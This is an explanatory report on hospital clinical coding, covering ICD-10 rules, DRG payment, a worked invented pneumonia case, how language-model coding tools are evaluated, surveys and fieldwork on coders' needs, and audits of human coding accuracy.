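# Clinical coding from hospital discharge documents with language models: what coders need, and what coding errors do to bills and patients

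## How a hospital stay is turned into codes and a payment

Clinical coding translates the record of a patient's care into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. A clinical coder, who is trained but need not be a doctor or nurse, reads what clinicians wrote during a hospital stay and assigns the codes, usually soon after the patient goes home. Insurers and governments use the codes to decide how much to pay the hospital for the stay. Health departments also use them to count diseases, regulators to compare hospitals' death and complication rates, and researchers to find patients among millions of stays.

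Hospitals and software companies now use language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, for part of this work. Some systems propose codes directly, while others summarize the stay for a coder to work from. Judging either kind requires knowing what coders do. They report what particular clinicians documented, which may differ from the patient's condition. The rules sometimes require a code for a disease the patient may not have, and sometimes forbid one for a disease that the laboratory results plainly suggest.

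Most countries take their diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, often in a national version. The American version is ICD-10-CM. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) set out the rules for using it in 121 pages, and federal law requires hospitals to follow them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, publishes the guidelines with another government body, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The current edition covers October 2026 to September 2027, the government's fiscal year 2027.

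### The coder's steps

Coding starts with the patient's record. A five-day stay can produce an emergency department note, an admission history, daily progress notes, notes from visiting specialists, nursing charts, laboratory and imaging reports and, if the patient had surgery, an operation report. The last document is the discharge summary, whose central part, the hospital course, describes what happened between admission and discharge. Coders rely on the summary because it is short and its writer knew how the illness turned out. But the clinician writes it for whoever will look after the patient next, and may leave out a problem that resolved during the stay. CMS and NCHS tell coders to review the entire record.

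As they read, coders pick out the conditions and procedures that may need a code and note who documented each one. A diagnosis normally counts only if it comes from a provider, meaning a physician or other practitioner legally responsible for establishing the patient's diagnosis. The few exceptions include the stage of a pressure ulcer, which can come from a nurse's note, and body mass index, which can come from a dietitian's note, but a provider must still have diagnosed the ulcer or the obesity.

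To look up a code, a coder must first find the term in the Alphabetic Index and then check the code in the Tabular List, which arranges all the codes in chapters. The index often gives only the beginning of a code, while the Tabular List has the complete code and notes that can change the choice. Codes have three to seven characters, and an incomplete code is invalid. For example, N18.3, for stage 3 chronic kidney disease, is invalid because the list divides it into N18.30, N18.31 and N18.32. Some notes bar two codes from appearing together, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of the same condition. Others set the order of codes, so that Parkinson's disease comes before the dementia it caused. American hospitals code inpatient procedures from a separate set, ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,256 codes this year according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, from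 ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists.

After assigning the codes, the coder chooses the principal diagnosis, the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". Because of the words "after study", if someone arrives with chest pain and the doctors conclude that it was a heart attack, the heart attack is the principal diagnosis, even though nobody knew it on arrival. When two conditions meet the definition equally well and no other rule settles the order, either may be listed first.

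The other reportable conditions follow as secondary diagnoses. Nearly every diagnosis carries a flag for whether the patient had it on admission: yes, no, unknown because the documentation is insufficient, or undetermined because the clinician cannot tell. People who use the data later rely on this flag to distinguish conditions the patient arrived with from harm that may have occurred during the stay.

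The coder then runs software called a grouper, which uses the codes to assign the stay to a payment category called a diagnosis-related group (DRG). If the record is unclear or contradictory, the coder sends the clinician a written question, called a query, and may have to regroup the stay after the answer. Some terms always require a query. For example, doctors use "urosepsis" loosely for anything from a urinary infection to a life-threatening one. The term has no default code, so the coder must ask what the doctor meant.

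Queries can also raise the bill. CCO, a company that trains coders, gives the example of a laboratory culture that identifies a specific organism when the doctor has written only "pneumonia". A query is legitimate there because the answer makes the record more precise. CCO also calls it the highest-yield query opportunity in pneumonia coding, because the organism can move the stay to a different DRG. It is hard to tell from the finished codes whether a coder sent the query for accuracy or for payment.

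Finally, the hospital submits the codes on a claim, and an audit may follow. The payer's reviewers ask for the record, code the stay again and, if they disagree, reduce or take back the payment. They look mainly for upcoding, which is reporting more conditions, or more serious ones, than the record supports. The opposite error, undercoding, loses the hospital money and gives the payer little reason to object. Some payers also include rules in their contracts for claims they distrust. *Sepsis Short Stays*, a policy of the North Dakota insurer BCBSND, applies a separate payment rule to many sepsis stays of three days or less. Coders make mistakes at every one of these steps, and auditors have measured how often.

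### Reportable, uncertain and inferred diagnoses

Much of the difficulty is in deciding which conditions in a record should be coded. Under the CMS and NCHS criteria, a secondary diagnosis qualifies if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. A fracture that healed years ago meets none of these criteria, however often it appears in the notes. Neither does a past illness that a doctor has copied into the summary from an earlier admission, unless it affects the present care, in which case a "history of" code may be right. Coders also don't separately code symptoms that are a routine part of a diagnosed disease, so a patient with pneumonia does not normally get a second code for fever.

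Doctors often send patients home without being sure what was wrong. In American hospitals, if the diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "likely", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", the coder reports it as if the patient had it. CMS and NCHS justify this on the grounds that the workup and early treatment tend to match those for the established disease. The rule applies only to uncertainty that remains at discharge, so a suspicion that the doctors dropped on the second day does not qualify. It also does not apply to HIV or COVID-19, where coders may report only confirmed cases. In outpatient care, coders must code the symptoms instead of a "probable" disease.

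England's national clinical coding standards, which the NHS maintains, have different rules for uncertain diagnoses. English coders treat a "probable" or "presumed" diagnosis as established, but if the doctor writes only "possible" or puts a question mark before the disease, they code the symptoms. A patient discharged with "possible pneumonia" is coded as having pneumonia in the United States but as having symptoms such as cough or breathlessness in England, so a coding tool that follows one country's rules can miscode the same text in the other.

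A laboratory value differs from an uncertain diagnosis because no doctor has named a disease. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a good example because its definition is largely numerical. CCO gives the usual criteria: a rise in blood creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days, or a urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for six hours or more. Anyone with the patient's chart could apply these criteria quickly.

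Under the American guidelines, a coder may not code an abnormal result unless the provider has indicated its clinical significance. If the provider responded to the result with further tests or treatment, the coder may ask the provider whether a diagnosis belongs in the record but may not add one. This is partly because diagnosing is legally the provider's responsibility, and partly because the patient's baseline may be uncertain or the doctor may have judged the result unimportant.

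A provider's written statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient for the code, whether or not the patient met anyone's clinical criteria. Many disputes with payers start here, because a code can be correct under the coding rules while an auditor argues from clinical measurements that the patient never had the disease.

Coders must make one kind of inference. When the index links two conditions by the word "with", they assume that one caused the other, unless the link is denied in the record or another guideline requires the doctor to state it. For example, if a doctor lists diabetes and chronic kidney disease on separate lines without connecting them, the coder will still report diabetic kidney disease. Matching the words in the text against code titles would miss it.

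### From codes to payment

A DRG is a group of stays that need roughly similar resources. Each group has a relative weight, which compares the average resources its patients need with the average for all Medicare patients (Optum, *eDRG 2027 Sample*). Medicare adopted the present version of the DRG system, which has tiers for severity, in fiscal year 2008 and uses it to pay most general hospitals. *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, lists 768 groups for fiscal year 2027, down from 772 the year before.

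Find-A-Code's *DRG Grouper* describes the steps the grouper follows. With a few exceptions, the software first uses the principal diagnosis to assign the stay to a broad category, such as diseases of the respiratory system. It then checks whether the patient had an operating-room procedure, which separates surgical groups from medical ones, and finds the group that fits. If that group has severity tiers, it looks for a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major one (MCC) among the secondary diagnoses.

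CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) lists three groups for ordinary pneumonia: DRG 193 with a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), 194 with a complication or comorbidity (CC) but no MCC, and 195 with neither. One CC is enough to move a stay from 195 to 194, and a second does not change the group. A single code can therefore determine the payment, even though most codes on a claim have no effect on it.

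The code depends on small differences in wording. *Common MCCs and CCs That Impact DRG Assignment*, a hospital reference sheet, lists *acute kidney injury* as a CC but *acute tubular necrosis*, which is damage to the kidney's tubules, as an MCC. Some CCs don't count when CMS's exclusion list pairs them with the patient's principal diagnosis. The lists also change from year to year. *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from AHIMA, the professional association for health records staff, reports that homelessness and several housing problems lost their CC status in October 2026. That change moved homeless patients with pneumonia and no other CC from DRG 194 to DRG 195.

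Medicare calculates the price by multiplying the weight by a national rate. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, from a state hospital association, gives a federal operating rate of $6,848.98 and a capital rate of $540.03. These figures predate a correction notice that CMS issued in late September. Together they give a price of about $7,389 for a stay with a weight of 1 and about $5,911 for one with a weight of 0.8. Medicare then adjusts for local wages and adds money for teaching hospitals, hospitals with many low-income patients and exceptionally costly stays. Apart from those additions, the payment for a given DRG is the same however much the hospital spent on the patient.

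England and Australia use the same general scheme with different code sets and payment groups. English coders use the WHO's ICD-10 for diagnoses and a British set, OPCS-4, for procedures. They code each consultant episode, the time a patient spends under one senior doctor, so a single stay can produce several sets of codes. Software sorts these into Healthcare Resource Groups, whose prices are used in contracts between the NHS bodies that buy care and the hospitals that provide it. Australian coders use ICD-10-AM, a national modification with companion procedure codes and its own standards, and stays are grouped into Australian Refined DRGs. An independent authority sets a national price for a unit of weighted activity, and public hospitals receive much of their money based on that price.

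### One patient, coded

This invented case shows how the rules work together. A 78-year-old woman comes to an American emergency department with fever and a cough. She has type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet, and stage 3b chronic kidney disease, but no high blood pressure. A chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and the emergency doctor writes "suspected sepsis", meaning a dangerous reaction of the whole body to infection. The hospital admits her and starts antibiotics. On day two the attending physician, the doctor in charge of her care, writes that sepsis has been ruled out. Her creatinine, which was at its usual 1.4 mg/dL on admission, rises to 2.3 on day three. A kidney specialist records "acute kidney injury" in a consultation note and orders fluids and daily blood tests. She recovers and goes home on day six. No culture identifies the organism. In the discharge summary the attending physician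 lists pneumonia, type 2 diabetes and stage 3b chronic kidney disease, but does not mention the kidney injury.

The correct codes are these four.

| Code | Title | Support in the record | Present on admission | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J18.9 | Pneumonia, unspecified organism | Attending physician's notes, discharge summary | Yes | Principal diagnosis; leads to DRGs 193–195 |
| N17.9 | Acute kidney failure, unspecified | Kidney specialist's note only | No | CC; leads to DRG 194 |
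| E11.22 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus with diabetic chronic kidney disease | Discharge summary, plus the "with" rule | Yes | None |
| N18.32 | Chronic kidney disease, stage 3b | Discharge summary | Yes | None |

The kidney injury is reportable even though the summary omits it, because the specialist who documented it counts as a provider, the condition required evaluation, treatment and monitoring, and nothing the attending physician wrote contradicts it. If the attending physician had written that her kidney function was unchanged, the coder would have had to send a query. If the record had contained only the creatinine results and the fluids, with no consultation note, the coder could have asked about them but could not have assigned N17.9 (ICD-10-CM lists acute kidney injury under its older name, acute kidney failure).

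Sepsis gets no code because the doctors had excluded it well before discharge. When a patient arrives with both sepsis and pneumonia, the sepsis code goes first, so a coder who relied on the emergency note would make sepsis the principal diagnosis. The pneumonia, now secondary, would count as an MCC, and the stay would move to DRG 871, which CMS uses for sepsis with an MCC and without prolonged ventilation.

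Coded correctly, the stay belongs in DRG 194. The payment this year is the national rate multiplied by the weight in Table 5 of CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026), then adjusted for the hospital. *Simple Pneumonia and Pleurisy with CC*, a web page that compiles CMS data for fiscal year 2023, gives two figures for the average Medicare payment for DRG 194, $5,238 and $5,733. Its companion page, *Simple Pneumonia and Pleurisy without CC/MCC*, gives about $4,100 for DRG 195, where the stay would fall without the kidney injury. These averages cover all kinds of hospitals and are three years old, so they are a better guide to the rough gap between tiers than to what any one hospital would receive today.

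### Language models, and how to score a list of codes

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage. Further training makes it good at following instructions. Given this woman's record and a request for ICD-10-CM codes, it produces the codes that its training makes likely to follow that text. Unless engineers connect it to the code lists, it looks nothing up and can return a code that does not exist. It writes a summary in the same way. The summary can include a fluent sentence that the record does not support, which this report calls an unsupported statement, or leave out a fact that matters, which it calls an omission.

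Researchers usually score a coder or a model against reference codes, the set they treat as correct for that stay. Suppose a model proposes five codes for this patient: J18.9, E11.22, N18.32, A41.9 (sepsis, unspecified organism) and R50.9 (fever). Three of them match the four reference codes. Precision is the share of proposed codes that are correct, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of reference codes the model found, here 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

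There are two common ways to average F1 over many stays. Micro-averaged F1 pools every code from every stay, so common conditions have the most influence on the score. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each code, so a rare disease counts as much as high blood pressure. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

None of these scores reflects the consequences of a mistake. In the example, the needless fever code lowers the model's score exactly as much as the false sepsis code, though the fever code would not change the bill and the sepsis code would move the stay into another family of DRGs. The order of the codes doesn't affect the scores either, so a list with the wrong principal diagnosis can score a perfect 1. The reference codes usually come from a human coder who worked on the same stay. If that coder had read only the discharge summary and missed the kidney injury,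 a model that correctly coded it from the specialist's note would lose precision.

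## What coders need: interviews, focus groups and workplace observation

Researchers have learned what coders need mostly by asking them, and occasionally by watching them work. For *Problems and Barriers during the Process of Clinical Coding* (2020), Alonso, Santos and colleagues ran four focus groups with ten coders from four public hospitals in Portugal, where all coders are physicians with extra training. The coders complained that their source documents varied from case to case and that handwriting was illegible. Having someone else type up codes they had written on paper introduced new errors. They also found some diagnoses hard to code, fell behind and lacked tools. They asked for standard documents, electronic coding, audits and managers who took coding seriously.

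Focus groups can identify problems but are too small to show how common they are. In *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) used earlier focus groups to write a national questionnaire. They sent it to about 1,400 contacts in May 2022, and 162 coders replied. The median respondent had 11 years' experience but coded for only eight hours a week. The researchers had no information about non-respondents, so they could not tell whether the unhappiest coders were the most likely to reply.

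The answers are also opinions, as nobody recoded any stays to check whether copied-and-pasted text or incomplete records produced more wrong codes. Two-thirds of the coders called copied-and-pasted text a frequent problem, and 82% thought it harmed coding. Incomplete records came up only occasionally, but 98% thought they harmed coding. Still, 78% of the coders considered the coded data good enough for paying hospitals.

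### The whole record, and the passage behind each code

Coders' reports of which documents they use are probably more reliable than their ranking of problems. In the Portuguese survey, all but one of the 162 coders used the discharge summary, 93% also used the daily clinical notes, and 91% used the surgical report. Most used the anaesthetic report, about half used test reports, and 41% used nursing records. Software that reads only the discharge summary therefore has less information than nearly all of these coders.

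The coders had reasons to look beyond the discharge summary. Almost two-thirds said that clinicians were more aware of the importance of recording the principal diagnosis than of recording secondary ones. Santos and colleagues note that in some Portuguese hospitals, a doctor who was not responsible for the patient writes the summary. In *Think AI and clinical coding is easy?*, Wissmann (2024), who heads Australia's association of health information managers, points out that software can use only documents it can read, which rules out many paper and scanned notes. Some documents also arrive after the coder has finished, so the codes may need review.

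Coders who have the whole record must search it for the relevant text, and one way to help is to show them the text behind each suggested code. *MKE-Coder* (2025) tested a system that does this for Chinese hospital records. Coders of intermediate experience judged the evidence it offered on 100 records. Almost half of the evidence sets fully supported the code, and nearly half supported it in part, leaving the coder to find the rest. The coders said that seeing evidence made them trust and accept the system more.

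The researchers counted a code as fully supported when the coder could accept it without reading the rest of the record. This is risky because another note may contradict the code. For the invented pneumonia patient in the previous section, the emergency doctor's note of "suspected sepsis" looks like good evidence for a sepsis code, but a note from day two gives the reason not to assign it. Supporting passages also don't help coders notice a condition the software never suggested, such as that patient's kidney injury. Coders need the passage behind each code, any passage that contradicts it, and some way to notice conditions the software missed.

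### The right detail, under the right rules

Coders need a diagnosis stated precisely enough to code. In the Portuguese survey, 95% said that coding suffered when no diagnosis had been established, and 86% said the same of unspecific diagnoses. Unexplained acronyms bothered 92%, and 83% thought a shared list of acronyms would help. A hospital could make such a list in a spreadsheet, though small requests like this are easy to overlook in discussions of artificial intelligence.

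The codes must also follow the rules of the country where the patient was treated. There is less evidence that coders want help with this, and it comes largely from people who speak for them. Wissmann (2025) writes in *Adopting AI for Clinical Coding* that Australian coding software would have to apply the conventions of ICD-10-AM, 139 national coding standards, further advice from national and state bodies, and a framework for coding practice, and keep up as all of them change. Wissmann also describes a national taskforce, whose members include coders, researchers, government representatives and software vendors, that has been working on a guideline for hospitals that want to adopt such software. Some more direct evidence comes from Portuguese coders, 93% of whom agreed that having support materials to hand makes coding more precise.

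### Computer suggestions as a rough draft

Fieldwork can show what people do with software, which may differ from what they say they want. In *Batman and Robin in Healthcare Knowledge Work*, Bossen and Pine (2023) studied clinical documentation integrity specialists, who review patients' charts in near real time and ask clinicians to make the documentation more accurate and complete. The specialists used software that scans the electronic record and suggests codes. Pine and Bossen's earlier article, *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*, described this as an emerging occupation that exists to produce more detailed data.

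The specialists Bossen and Pine studied found the software useful even though its suggestions were often wrong, sometimes comically so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reports that the specialists treated the output as a "rough draft", which they checked and corrected and for which they kept full responsibility. Bossen and Pine attributed the software's success to several conditions. It fitted flexibly into the work and helped the specialists make sense of a chart. The specialists could experiment with it, stayed in control, and knew that it was unreliable in predictable ways.

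That last condition may not hold for language models. Coders can watch for words they know a program misreads, and they can easily reject a ridiculous suggestion. But a language model can suggest a wrong code that looks plausible and comes with a fluent explanation. The software in this fieldwork came before today's models, so the specialists' ease with it is weak evidence that coders would catch a newer system's errors. Most other research in this area didn't measure errors either. Strong and colleagues found only 11 studies of administrative and documentation work. Four of them assessed the quality of the output against a correct answer, and nine included interviews, observation or similar methods.

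Other researchers have consulted coders about the design of their tools. For a Scandinavian trial, *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), the developers discussed with coders how many codes the program should suggest and settled on five to seven. Venkatesh, Raza and Kvedar (2023), in *Automating the overburdened clinical coding system*, argue that coders should also be able to feed their corrections back into the software. In a Taiwanese trial, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, adoption of the tool rose from 37% to 91% over 13 weeks of training and management support, though adoption is a poor measure of whether coders still check each suggestion.

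### Asking the clinician

Software cannot find a diagnosis that nobody wrote down, so the coder has to query the clinician, who may be slow to answer. Among the Portuguese coders, 39% agreed that clinicians replied quickly and adequately, and 44% disagreed. Most also thought that clinicians lacked the time to document in enough detail. Documentation specialists in the United States report a better situation. In ACDIS's *Industry Overview Survey* (2024), 69% of respondents said that clinicians answered more than 90% of queries, up from 60% a year earlier. The response rate includes replies that do not settle the question.

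American coders face limits on how they can query clinicians. The provider's documentation justifies the code, so a coder who told the doctor what to write would in effect be making the diagnosis. The professional bodies AHIMA and ACDIS therefore have joint guidelines against leading queries, which steer the clinician towards a particular diagnosis or are not supported by the record. *Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists*, a guide by the consultancy HIA, calls permitted querying "compliant querying".

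If the invented patient's record lacked the kidney specialist's note, a coder could send the doctor a query that set out the creatinine results and the treatment and asked what diagnosis, if any, they represented. The query could offer a choice of answers, provided that the record supported each one and the doctor could also reply "other" or "unable to determine". "Please document acute kidney injury" would be leading, and a yes-or-no question that introduced the diagnosis for the first time would generally be leading too. The diagnosis would raise the payment in this case, but the coder must not mention that.

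*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at Amazon, describes using a language model to write the queries. The model drafts a note or a list of codes, mostly from the transcript of a doctor's conversation with a patient. It then either asks one question of up to 20 words or asks nothing. After an answer of up to five words, it revises the draft. The cycle can repeat, and in the experiments it ran up to five times.

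The main test used 3,000 primary-care visits in the United States, which are much simpler than hospital stays. The codes scored an F1 of 31.4 out of 100 with no questions, 38.7 with one question and 44.3 with five. The researchers also ran the system on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital. The gain was smaller there, from 41.9 to 47.6.

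The same language model answered these questions in place of a doctor. For the coding task, it was given the reference codes and their descriptions, though the researchers removed anything that looked like a code from its replies. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit. A real doctor can be mistaken or too busy to reply, and the researchers did not measure how much time the questions would take.

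Even with an informed clinician available to answer, about 9% of the model's questions in the primary-care visits made the result worse. Often the model asked about something already settled, or rewrote the draft after an answer that added nothing. In about a third of the harmful cases, the answer supplied a detail that the source did not document, such as a subtype or the side of the body. In a real hospital, such an answer would put an unsupported detail into the record under a doctor's name.

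Coding also needed harder questions than note-writing did. Simple yes-or-no or recall questions achieved nearly all the possible improvement in the notes, but the codes kept improving when the model asked clinicians to make fine distinctions, such as whether a condition was acute. Those questions took clinicians the most effort, and they come closest to breaking the rule against leading queries. The researchers rated every question on five qualities, including importance and difficulty, but not on whether it was leading. The 20-word limit also leaves little room for the clinical findings that a proper query should include. It is untested whether an auditor would accept the system's queries.

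The most useful result for hospitals may be the analysis of what the first drafts lacked. A language model sorted the missing facts by cause, and no human coder checked the results, so the shares are rough. About 47% of the missing facts, such as examination findings that nobody had spoken aloud, could come only from the clinician. Another 33% were already elsewhere in the patient's electronic record, and 15% were in the transcript but the drafting model had left them out. If these shares are about right, better access to the record and more careful drafting would make nearly half of the questions unnecessary.

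### Sixty cases a day

Coders have little time for each case. In *Automated clinical coding*, Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) reported that a coder in NHS Scotland usually codes about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes. This is the figure people usually quote. They also reported that a department of 25 to 30 coders usually codes more than 20,000 cases a month, or roughly 35 a day for each coder. Leave, training and part-time hours may explain the difference, in which case 60 would be the count for a full day of coding. Many of the cases are presumably short day visits. For a long stay, eight minutes would barely be enough to read the discharge summary. These summaries average around 1,500 words in one American intensive care collection. Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the figure of 60 a year later without a new count.

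Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust had a backlog of 18,263 consultant episodes for a team of 29 coders, according to its *Clinical Coding* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request. That is about 630 each, or ten to eleven days' work at the Scottish rate if no new patients arrived. NHS Scotland put the hospital records of one national centre at 62% complete for the quarter to September 2025 and 47% for the next quarter. The centre blamed staffing problems both times, including long-term sickness and the hours that experienced staff spent training new ones. In Portugal, about a third of surveyed coders reported delays of two months or more, and half agreed that a fall in the number of coders had contributed.

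Hiring is slow because training an expert coder takes months or longer. Nelson's *Holistic transformation of clinical coding services* describes a Welsh health board that struggled to recruit accredited coders after the pandemic, when the share of its records with codes fell below 70%. Its staff had limited interest in overtime, and it had no extra money for contractors. In *Desperate shortage of clinical coders creates financial uncertainty*, Farr, who chairs a network of NHS data chiefs, appeals to national leaders to train more coders.

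Another Welsh board, Swansea Bay University Health Board (2026), is recruiting trainees while introducing automatic coding. By March 2026 its coders were using a model to help code neurology episodes, with rheumatology and cataracts to follow. The board coded 11,853 episodes in September 2025, its highest monthly total in over 18 months, but attributed much of this to a separate change, "primary diagnosis and procedure coding". The name suggests that coders now record only the main diagnosis and procedure for some episodes. If so, the board gained speed by leaving out secondary diagnoses. Managers under pressure could use a language model in the same way, to get through more cases in the same eight minutes instead of giving coders longer to read the difficult ones.

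### Jobs and skill

Wissmann describes Australia's coding workforce as concerned about its future with AI, but argues that the technology has a place in the work. Opinion within the profession varies. One health information manager commented below Wissmann's article that it was time to compare people's accuracy with the software's, and suspected that people would prove less accurate. *Coders on Borrowed Time*, a trade-press forecast from RACmonitor, predicts that machines will handle more than 80% of coding after 2035 and that people will move into auditing, compliance and training. The forecast extrapolates from other fields and is not based on a survey of coders or employers.

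The shortage of coders makes mass redundancy look unlikely in the near term, at least in Britain, and a change in the job more plausible. Dong and colleagues asked whether coders would become editors or analysts of machine-made codes, what new skills they would need and whether they would trust the system, but left these questions open. An editor must be able to recognize a wrong code, and coders have so far learned this by coding. Trainees who start by approving suggestions may never develop the judgment that made the documentation specialists' rough drafts safe to use. Strong and colleagues say that how repeated reliance on such systems affects people's skills still needs long-term study.

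## How often human coding is wrong: audits of coded records

In an audit of clinical coding, a second expert reads the records for a sample of stays that the hospital has already coded, codes them again and compares the two lists. The auditor counts the codes that differ, then runs both lists through the grouper to see how many stays change payment category. The number of stays that change category is usually smaller than the number of codes that differ, because most codes on a claim don't affect the payment.

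Auditors differ in how they choose records and in what they check. CIHI, Canada's national health information institute, selects hospitals with more than 1,000 records a year, draws records from them and has outside specialists recode these. *Development and validation of data quality rules in administrative health data* uses the new codes as Canada's reference standard because highly trained coders assigned them. Other auditors work from a checklist. For *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, two nurses who had once worked as coders read 2,002 charts and noted which of 32 conditions each patient had. Such a checklist can reveal missed conditions, but it doesn't test whether the coder chose a specific enough code or put the codes in the right order.

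### Five kinds of error

A coder could make at least five kinds of error with the invented pneumonia patient. The coder could omit her acute kidney injury. N18.31, for stage 3a kidney disease, would be wrong because she has stage 3b, and N18.30, for stage 3 with no further detail, would be too general. Listing all four correct codes but putting the kidney injury first would take the stay out of the pneumonia DRGs. A sepsis code would be unsupported because her doctors had ruled sepsis out. Payers look for unsupported codes, as one insurer did with anaemia.

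The most detailed breakdown of coding errors comes from an English audit, *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (CHKS, 2014). CHKS, a company working for the Department of Health, audited 8,990 consultant episodes at 50 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Nearly half of the errors in secondary diagnoses were omissions, and in roughly a third the coder had recorded the condition inaccurately. Only 19% were codes that should not have been there, although the bodies that pay the trusts had suspected them of coding too many secondary diagnoses.

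Some of those omissions are debatable. English coders must always report certain conditions, but should report others only if they were clinically relevant to the stay. These other conditions made up 46% of the missing diagnoses. Doctors rarely wrote down which conditions were relevant, so the auditors treated every condition in the notes as relevant. They would have counted it as an error if a coder deliberately left out an old, inactive problem.

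CHKS also found errors that came from habit. Some coders always listed a particular shoulder operation first, whatever the patient's main condition. Others were not yet following a new rule that a patient with heart disease and an old heart attack needs two codes instead of one. Some trusts never corrected a provisional diagnosis after the biopsy result arrived.

### Error rates in Britain and Greece

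*Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012) combined 32 studies of British data that compared discharge codes with patients' notes or clinical registries. The median accuracy was 83.2%, which is the figure people quote most often for Britain. Individual studies ranged from 50.5% to 97.8%, so the median is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular hospital.

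Coding has been more accurate in Scotland. An assessment for 2019–20, which Dong and colleagues cite, put the accuracy of main conditions at 92.5% for the first three characters of the code and 88.8% for four. The three-character code J18, for example, covers pneumonia with no specified organism, and the fourth character gives the type. In nearly 4% of records, the coder had therefore chosen the right category but the wrong detail within it. Coders had also missed around 20% of common conditions, so coding can be accurate for the main diagnosis and still omit many others.

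Accuracy also varies by specialty. ISD Scotland's *Assessment of SMR02 Data Scotland 2017-2018* (2019), an audit of maternity records, found the main condition correct to three characters in 72% of cases, against a minimum standard of 90%. Accuracy varied widely between hospitals, but 13 of the 16 items also audited in 2008/09 had become more accurate.

England's coding audits started in 2007. *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, from the British finance managers' association HFMA, reports that the error rate fell from 16% to 11% over about three years, based on random samples in four specialties. In 2013/14, CHKS audited 50 trusts and found that 8.8% of primary diagnoses and 11.4% of secondary diagnoses were wrong at the average trust. These figures don't continue the earlier trend, because CHKS chose 40 of the trusts for their expected poor quality.

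Corrections changed the payment for 7.0% of stays, ranging from 1.1% at the best trust to 45.8% at the worst. CHKS calls the 7.0% an average, but its separate averages for the randomly chosen trusts (7.1%) and the at-risk ones (9.5%) are both higher, so the 7.0% is probably a median. The errors added up to 4.1% of the value of the stays. Overpayments and underpayments almost cancelled out, leaving hospitals underpaid by 0.1%.

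That balance depended partly on who picked the records. CHKS chose half of them centrally, from payment groups whose price depends on secondary diagnoses, and the hospitals had undercharged for these. Local payers chose the other half, often from areas that worried them, and the hospitals had overcharged for those. An accurate audit can therefore find overcharging or undercharging at the same hospital, depending on how the records were chosen.

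In a much larger audit on Crete, auditors checked 133,922 hospital cases. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* (2024) reports that they changed the primary diagnosis in 6.6% of cases and a secondary diagnosis in 27.6%, but the DRG (payment group) in only 6.7%. They also marked the file as incomplete in 29% of cases. The share of stays that changed payment group is close to the English share, but this may be a coincidence, because the two countries use different payment groups and the English sample was not random.

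### Incomplete discharge summaries

Auditors often blame the source documents. In the English audits, 48% of trusts used the discharge summary as the only or main source for coding, and the auditors judged that these summaries were often poor and incomplete. If several consultants had looked after a patient, the summary covered only the last consultant's care. The full notes were sometimes no easier to use, with loose sheets and volumes held together by elastic bands. But CHKS did not compare the error rates of good and bad summaries.

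Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, compared a Malaysian teaching hospital's codes with codes assigned independently by experts. (Casemix is a general name for payment by groups such as DRGs.) They sampled 445 of about 31,000 discharges from 2023, across medicine, surgery, orthopaedics, and obstetrics and gynaecology. A medical officer trained in coding and a casemix expert recoded the principal diagnosis without seeing the hospital's code, and a more senior expert settled any disagreement. The audit did not cover secondary diagnoses or the final payment group.

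The hospital's coders recorded the correct principal diagnosis in 340 of the 445 records (76.4%). Malaysia's health ministry sets a target of 90%.

| Comparison | Accuracy in first group | Accuracy in second group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary complete / incomplete | 81.4% | 40.4% | <0.001 |
| Coding finished within 3 days of discharge / later | 79.4% | 68.5% | 0.02 |
| Coder with a degree / without | 76.9% | 75.2% | 0.71 |
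| Coder with 10 or more years' service / fewer | 78.9% | 74.0% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary length of stay / unusual | 76.0% | 77.9% | 0.69 |

The 40.4% figure seems slightly wrong. The paper divides 21 correct records by 52, but its counts give 53 incomplete summaries, which would make the figure 39.6%.

In the Malaysian study, a summary was "complete" if it stated the principal diagnosis in full, without abbreviations or vague terms such as "unwell". The invented patient's summary would meet this low standard because it names pneumonia, even though it omits her kidney injury. The result therefore covers summaries that fail to say clearly why the patient was in hospital, but not missing secondary diagnoses.

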